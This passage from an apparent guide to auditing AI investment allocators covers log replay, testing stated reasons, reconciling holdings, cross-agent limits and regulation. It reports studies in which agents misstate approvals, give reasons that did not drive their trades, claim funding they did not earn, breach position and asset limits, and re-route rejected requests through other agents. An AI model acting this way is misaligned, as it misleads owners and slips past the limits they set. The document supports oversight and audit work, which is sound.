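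If a mandate requires a person to confirm large orders, the auditor should also look for that person's signed confirmation, not an agent's note that somebody approved the order. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated companies in which several AI agents divided the work. In one simulation, a finance manager expressed tentative support for a customer's discount, and the agents passed this on through summaries and database entries. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether the company had approved the discount or even submitted it for approval. Adding database fields for the approver's details didn't help.

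### What a replay can prove

Suppose the account in the sample mandate is worth $100 million, with $69 million in shares, and the system orders another $800,000 of a share fund. The order check calculates that shares would make up 69.8 percent of the account, under the 70 percent limit, and lets the order through. An auditor who runs the same code on the recorded holdings and prices should also get 69.8 percent. If the result is different, someone has changed the code or the records since. If the log shows that an order went through at 70.4 percent, the check failed or someone bypassed it.

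A successful replay shows that the decision conformed to the policy, but not that the policy was sound. Suppose the policy file mistakenly doesn't count emerging-market funds as shares, and the account holds $5 million in those funds. The true weight of shares is 74.8 percent, yet the order will pass every replay. An outdated price would also produce the same wrong answer each time. The auditor therefore has to compare the policy file with the signed mandate clause by clause, and the recorded prices with an outside source.

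Replaying the model's own decision is harder, because language models usually generate text partly at random and can give different answers to identical prompts. Barton and colleagues gave models the same recorded market situations three times and required them to choose a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed the asset or the direction of the trade in 35 percent of 280 cases, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95 percent. The changes did not measurably worsen the results, since the choices were about as good as chance either way. Setting the randomness to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it when another company runs the model.

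If a replay produces a different order from the original, that alone is not evidence of tampering. The auditor can instead run the system repeatedly and measure how often it behaves in a particular way. Suppose the auditor runs it 200 times on the inputs from a turbulent day, and none of the orders it proposes would break a hard limit. When no violations occur, a rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range at 3 divided by the number of runs, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. If the system proposes 5,000 orders a year in such conditions, up to 75 might break a hard limit, and the outside check would have to catch them all.

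A replay also cannot show how much money a different decision would have made in live trading, because the copy's orders don't affect the recorded prices, while real orders might have moved the market.

### Written reasons

The reason an AI agent gives for an order may not be what caused it. Barton and colleagues studied agents that traded with borrowed money on an exchange that liquidated, or forcibly closed, a position once losses had used up most of the collateral. One proposed safeguard was to make each agent calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents wrote this figure down in 45 percent of the sessions in which they opened a position, but doing so made no difference to the size of the position. They were liquidated in 5.8 percent of cases when they stated the figure and 1.2 percent when they did not. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to mention the figure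 when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

An auditor can test the system's stated reason for a trade by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the system sold shares and gave a rise in volatility as the reason. The auditor reruns the decision 100 times with the recorded inputs and 100 times with volatility reset to its earlier level. If the system sells in 80 of the first runs and 78 of the second, the rise in volatility had little to do with the sale. If it sells in 80 of the first and 20 of the second, volatility clearly mattered, although other things may have too.

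An agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping because they can help the auditor find mistakes. The agent with the deleted strategy exposed its mistake by citing that strategy. Other agents said they had earned funding, a type of interest, on a trading venue that paid none, a claim that anyone with the account statement could have disproved.

### Holdings and independent records

In the third step, the auditor repeats the custodian's daily check for every day since the last audit. Daily closing positions may not be enough for an AI system, because an allocator that trades every few minutes could exceed its share limit at eleven in the morning and be back within it by the close. The auditor can use the broker's time-stamped records to rebuild the holdings after each trade.

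The system's own log cannot replace these records. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9 percent of the agents' requests to other software failed even though the connection had reported success. In another case, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without the protective orders meant to limit their losses. The auditor should therefore match each order in the log, including protective orders not yet triggered, with one that the broker received.

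### Is it the model or the software?

The most detailed published test of whether trading agents keep to their limits comes from Hygentra AI, a company that sells such agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah et al., 2026) examined four agents that the company ran from February to August 2026. The agents closed 2,627 positions, nearly all in cryptocurrencies. About 82 percent of these were simulated trades at live prices, and the rest were real orders. Each position had a declared stop, a loss at which the software would close it.

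| Test | Result | What the test does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Did losses stay within the declared stops? | 97.5 percent of the total loss did | How many trades went past their stop |
| Did agents set wider stops in volatile markets? | No, and one set narrower ones | The size of the position |
| Did agents set wider stops after losses? | No | The size of the position |
| Did agents trade more often after losses? | No | The size of the position |
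| Did agents hold at most five positions at once? | In 23 of 24 trading runs | Positions the same agent held in another run |

In the remaining run, an agent held as many as seven positions and stayed above the limit for 28 days. It ended up the most profitable of the four, so an owner who looked only at returns would have had no reason to investigate.

The figure of 97.5 percent is less impressive than it sounds because part of a loss that goes past its stop still counts as within the stop. If a position with a 1 percent stop loses 3 percent, for example, a third of the loss counts. Depending on the agent, between 1.7 and 12.5 percent of losing positions went past their stop by more than a small tolerance. The tests for raising the stakes measure only the distance to the stop and how often the agent traded, so an agent that doubled its position after every loss and kept the same 1 percent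 stop would pass, even though it had doubled the money at risk.

The trade log also contains 165 positions, about 6 percent of the total, in two cryptocurrencies that were not on the declared list of assets. Naja and colleagues kept them in the analysis and report that excluding them changes no result. But under an ordinary mandate each purchase would be an active breach, which none of the five tests checks for.

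Much of the discipline came from the surrounding software. The model chose the asset, direction, stop and profit target, but a separate engine opened and closed the positions, so a position closing at its stop is mainly evidence that the engine worked. For 12 days in August, while the company was moving its systems, a configuration setting turned off the engine's stops and profit targets, and no model was involved. The agent that lost money kept to its stops about as well as the ones that made money, so compliance was weak evidence of skill.

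Barton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with many more agents. Their laboratory, DX Research Group, built and ran both systems it studied.

| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 21 days in February and March | June to August |
| Agents | 3,505 accounts, called vaults, all using the same model | Between 500 and 599 in total, most of them using one model |
| Money | Cryptocurrency that users had deposited | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 |
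| Market | 12 highly speculative tokens | About 100 contracts with leverage |
| Result | The median vault lost about half its value | A loss overall, with fewer winning trades than comparable private traders |

Users set five sliders, including one for risk and one for how often to trade, and could add written instructions. In the second fleet, each step on the risk slider raised leverage (the size of the position relative to the money behind it) by about 0.4. The layout of the market data also affected the agents' choices. The data listed the three assets that had risen most, and agents picked the third-ranked asset far more often than the fourth, which wasn't listed. Barton and colleagues estimate that being listed made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen.

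The two fleets also resolved contradictory instructions in opposite ways. In the first, a low setting for trading frequency restrained agents even though their written instructions urged them to trade, while agents in the second often followed the written instructions instead. An owner cannot tell from reading a mandate which of two conflicting instructions an AI system will follow, so the auditor should test this by deliberately entering a conflict.

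The simulated trades in the second fleet did not account for an order's effect on the price, and the software closed failing positions later than a real exchange would have. Barton and colleagues have also retracted three of their earlier findings. Neither fleet resembles a pension account, but the records from both still support the view that an owner should examine the software around a model at least as closely as the model itself.

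To separate the model's own compliance from the software's enforcement, an auditor can count the orders that the software blocked. Suppose an allocator proposes 10,000 orders in a quarter and the software blocks 400. The holdings comply fully, but only 96 percent of the proposed orders do. If the software blocks 900 in the next quarter, the holdings still comply, but their compliance depends much more on the software. The model's own behaviour also matters if the model can look for a way around the software.

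### Conduct that keeps the rules

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions from the second fleet into six groups by how volatile the market had been before each trade. The median leverage was 5 in every group, so the agents took more risk in volatile markets without changing the number that a simple rule would test.

| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly move in the market | 0.31% | 1.75% |
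| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
| The same move as a share of the money at stake | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| Positions the exchange would have closed by force | 0.7% | 4.3% |

The median position in each group would satisfy a leverage cap of 5, but the one in the volatile market carried almost six times the risk of the other. Such a cap is meant to limit losses, so the auditor should also calculate the risk of each position.

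The tests for human managers, such as comparing bond yields and adding up option obligations, also work on an AI allocator's holdings. But an auditor can also run experiments on an AI system that are impossible with a person. To test whether the allocator gambles when it falls behind, the auditor can give two copies the same market data and holdings, tell one that the account is 3 points behind its benchmark and the other that it is 3 points ahead, and compare the risks they take.

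After 100 runs each, the copy that is behind proposes portfolios with an average tracking error of 1.9 percent, and the other copy's average is 1.2 percent. Both averages are within the 2 percent limit, so an ordinary compliance test might find nothing. If individual runs vary by about 0.5 points around their average, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.07 points between the two averages. The actual gap of 0.7 points is ten times that, so the system is raising its risk in response to past losses.

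The auditor should first compare two identical copies of the allocator to see how much they differ by chance. When Barton and colleagues did this with live agents, identical instructions led to results about $3,500 apart. In another comparison, shifting the start of the same strategy by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. The positions the copies choose are therefore a better measure than profits in such experiments.

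### Adding up across agents

AI agents that each stay within their own limits can together exceed the owner's limits. Ma and colleagues showed this in a simulated customer service department, where five AI agents, each handling a different part of the service, dealt in turn with the same customer. Each agent could pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but company policy allowed no more than $40 per customer per quarter.

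The agents exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those they did so through payments that each agent was allowed to make. In one run, the first three agents had paid exactly $40. The billing agent looked up that total and paid another $10. The next agent saw $50 and paid $15, for a final total of $65.

More information would not have solved the problem, because in about two-thirds of the runs that broke the cap, the agent that crossed it already had the earlier total. Only one of the 48 acknowledged the cap.

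Ma and colleagues designed the simulation to make this failure likely. The customer asked for money and concealed earlier payments, and the agents' satisfaction scores rose when they paid. The cap appeared only in a staff handbook that the agents had to search for, and no software enforced it. The result therefore does not estimate how often real companies would have this problem. But all ten AI models they tested exceeded the cap at least once, so switching models is not a dependable remedy.

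As a remedy, they tried adding up all payments to the customer before releasing a new one. In 20 further runs with one model, the agents never exceeded the cap. However, some requests that the finance agent had rejected came back through another agent, which approved them on its own authority. The total stayed below $40, but the rejections had no effect. A log of rejected requests would let the software recognise a second attempt.

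The same arithmetic applies when an owner has several allocators. Suppose five allocators manage $20 million each, and the owner wants no more than $5 million of the combined $100 million in any one company.

| Rule | Most the five could hold in one company | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each may hold up to 10 percent of its own account | $10 million | The owner's cap can fail while every allocator complies |
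| Each may hold up to 5 percent of its own account | $5 million | An allocator with a good idea can invest only $1 million in it, even if the others hold none |
| Software checks each order against a shared total of $5 million | $5 million | The first allocator to buy can use up the whole cap |

Separate limits for each agent protect the owner only if they add up to no more than the owner's own limit. Otherwise, somebody has to enforce the total whenever an agent places an order. Combining the two methods works well here. Each allocator could hold up to 10 percent of its account, or $2 million, subject to the shared total. No allocator could then use up the whole cap, but one with a good idea could still invest twice as much in it as under the 5 percent rule.

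Running an agent more than once at the same time can get around a limit on its positions. From May, Hygentra ran each of its four agents twice at the same time and counted the five-position limit separately for each run, so one agent could hold ten positions without a breach. In 31 percent of cases when the second run opened a position, the first already had one in the same asset and direction, so the agent was in effect adding to the same bet.

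Allocators built on the same model may also make the same trades. In Barton and colleagues' first fleet, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within one hour on 1 March. The average overlap between two vaults' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47 during the 21 days, on a scale where 0 means no tokens in common and 1 means identical lists. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. Because all the vaults used one model and faced the same market, the record cannot show how much of this the model caused. Still, an owner should not assume that five allocators built on the same model will diversify one another, just as it should not assume this of human managers who share a view. The auditor can give all five the same inputs and measure how closely their proposed trades match.

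### Can AI systems do the checking?

An owner might hope to hand the audit to another AI system. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) tested how well language models perform such tasks, first without finance tools and then with written procedures and ready-made scripts. A perfect answer scores 1.

| Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Check a portfolio against its mandate | 0.60 | 0.78 |
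| Propose trades that restore compliance | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank the portfolio's main risks | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Estimate the loss in a market shock | 0.02 | 0.28 |

These averages cover eight models on 40 cases per task and exclude a ninth model that failed at everything. In the mandate check, 40 percent of the score depends on the overall verdict and 60 percent on the share of individual rules judged correctly. A model that judges four of five rules correctly but calls a non-compliant portfolio compliant still scores 0.48, so the average of 0.78 does not mean that models judged 78 percent of the portfolios correctly.

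The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the best ones now available. The software around them again affected the results. When Bek and colleagues repeated the test with a different agent program and a slightly different set of models, the average for these four tasks with tools rose from 0.49 to 0.79.

A language model, even a much better one, is the wrong tool for the basic check. Bek and colleagues generated the correct answers with an ordinary program that applied fixed formulas. An owner with such a program doesn't need a language model to check whether 5.1 percent exceeds a 5 percent limit.

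Language models are more useful for reading long records and finding problems that nobody has written a rule for. Ma and colleagues built an AI auditor and gave it 100 logs from their simulations, 44 of which contained a known failure. It identified all 44. In 80 of its 81 findings, every citation led to a real step in the log. When the same model received only a simple request for a written report, every citation led to a real step in 42 of its 87 findings. A citation can lead to a real step without supporting the conclusion, so a person still has to read the cited step.

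Another model with the same full instructions found only 18 of the 44 failures. An owner should therefore test an AI auditor on logs with known faults, including the kinds the owner fears most, before relying on it. The auditor should also run on a different model from the allocator. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to favour their own outputs, and two copies of one model may miss the same faults.

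### What regulators expect

Securities regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in December 2025 that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or make decisions that are hard to trace (*2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*). It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. The report created no new obligations, but FINRA's rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a broker uses.

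Older rules on automated trading are more specific. Under the American market access rule, a broker that connects to an exchange must check orders automatically before sending them, using controls it manages itself, and must review those controls every year. EU standards require investment firms that trade by algorithm to test a new system before using it, assess their systems every year and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

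These rules mainly protect markets and brokers from faulty or excessive orders. An order can pass every required check and still break the owner's issuer cap or leave too little cash to pay pensions. If the owner wants an auditor to test for these problems, the mandate has to grant the right to an audit and access to the logs and a working copy of the system.
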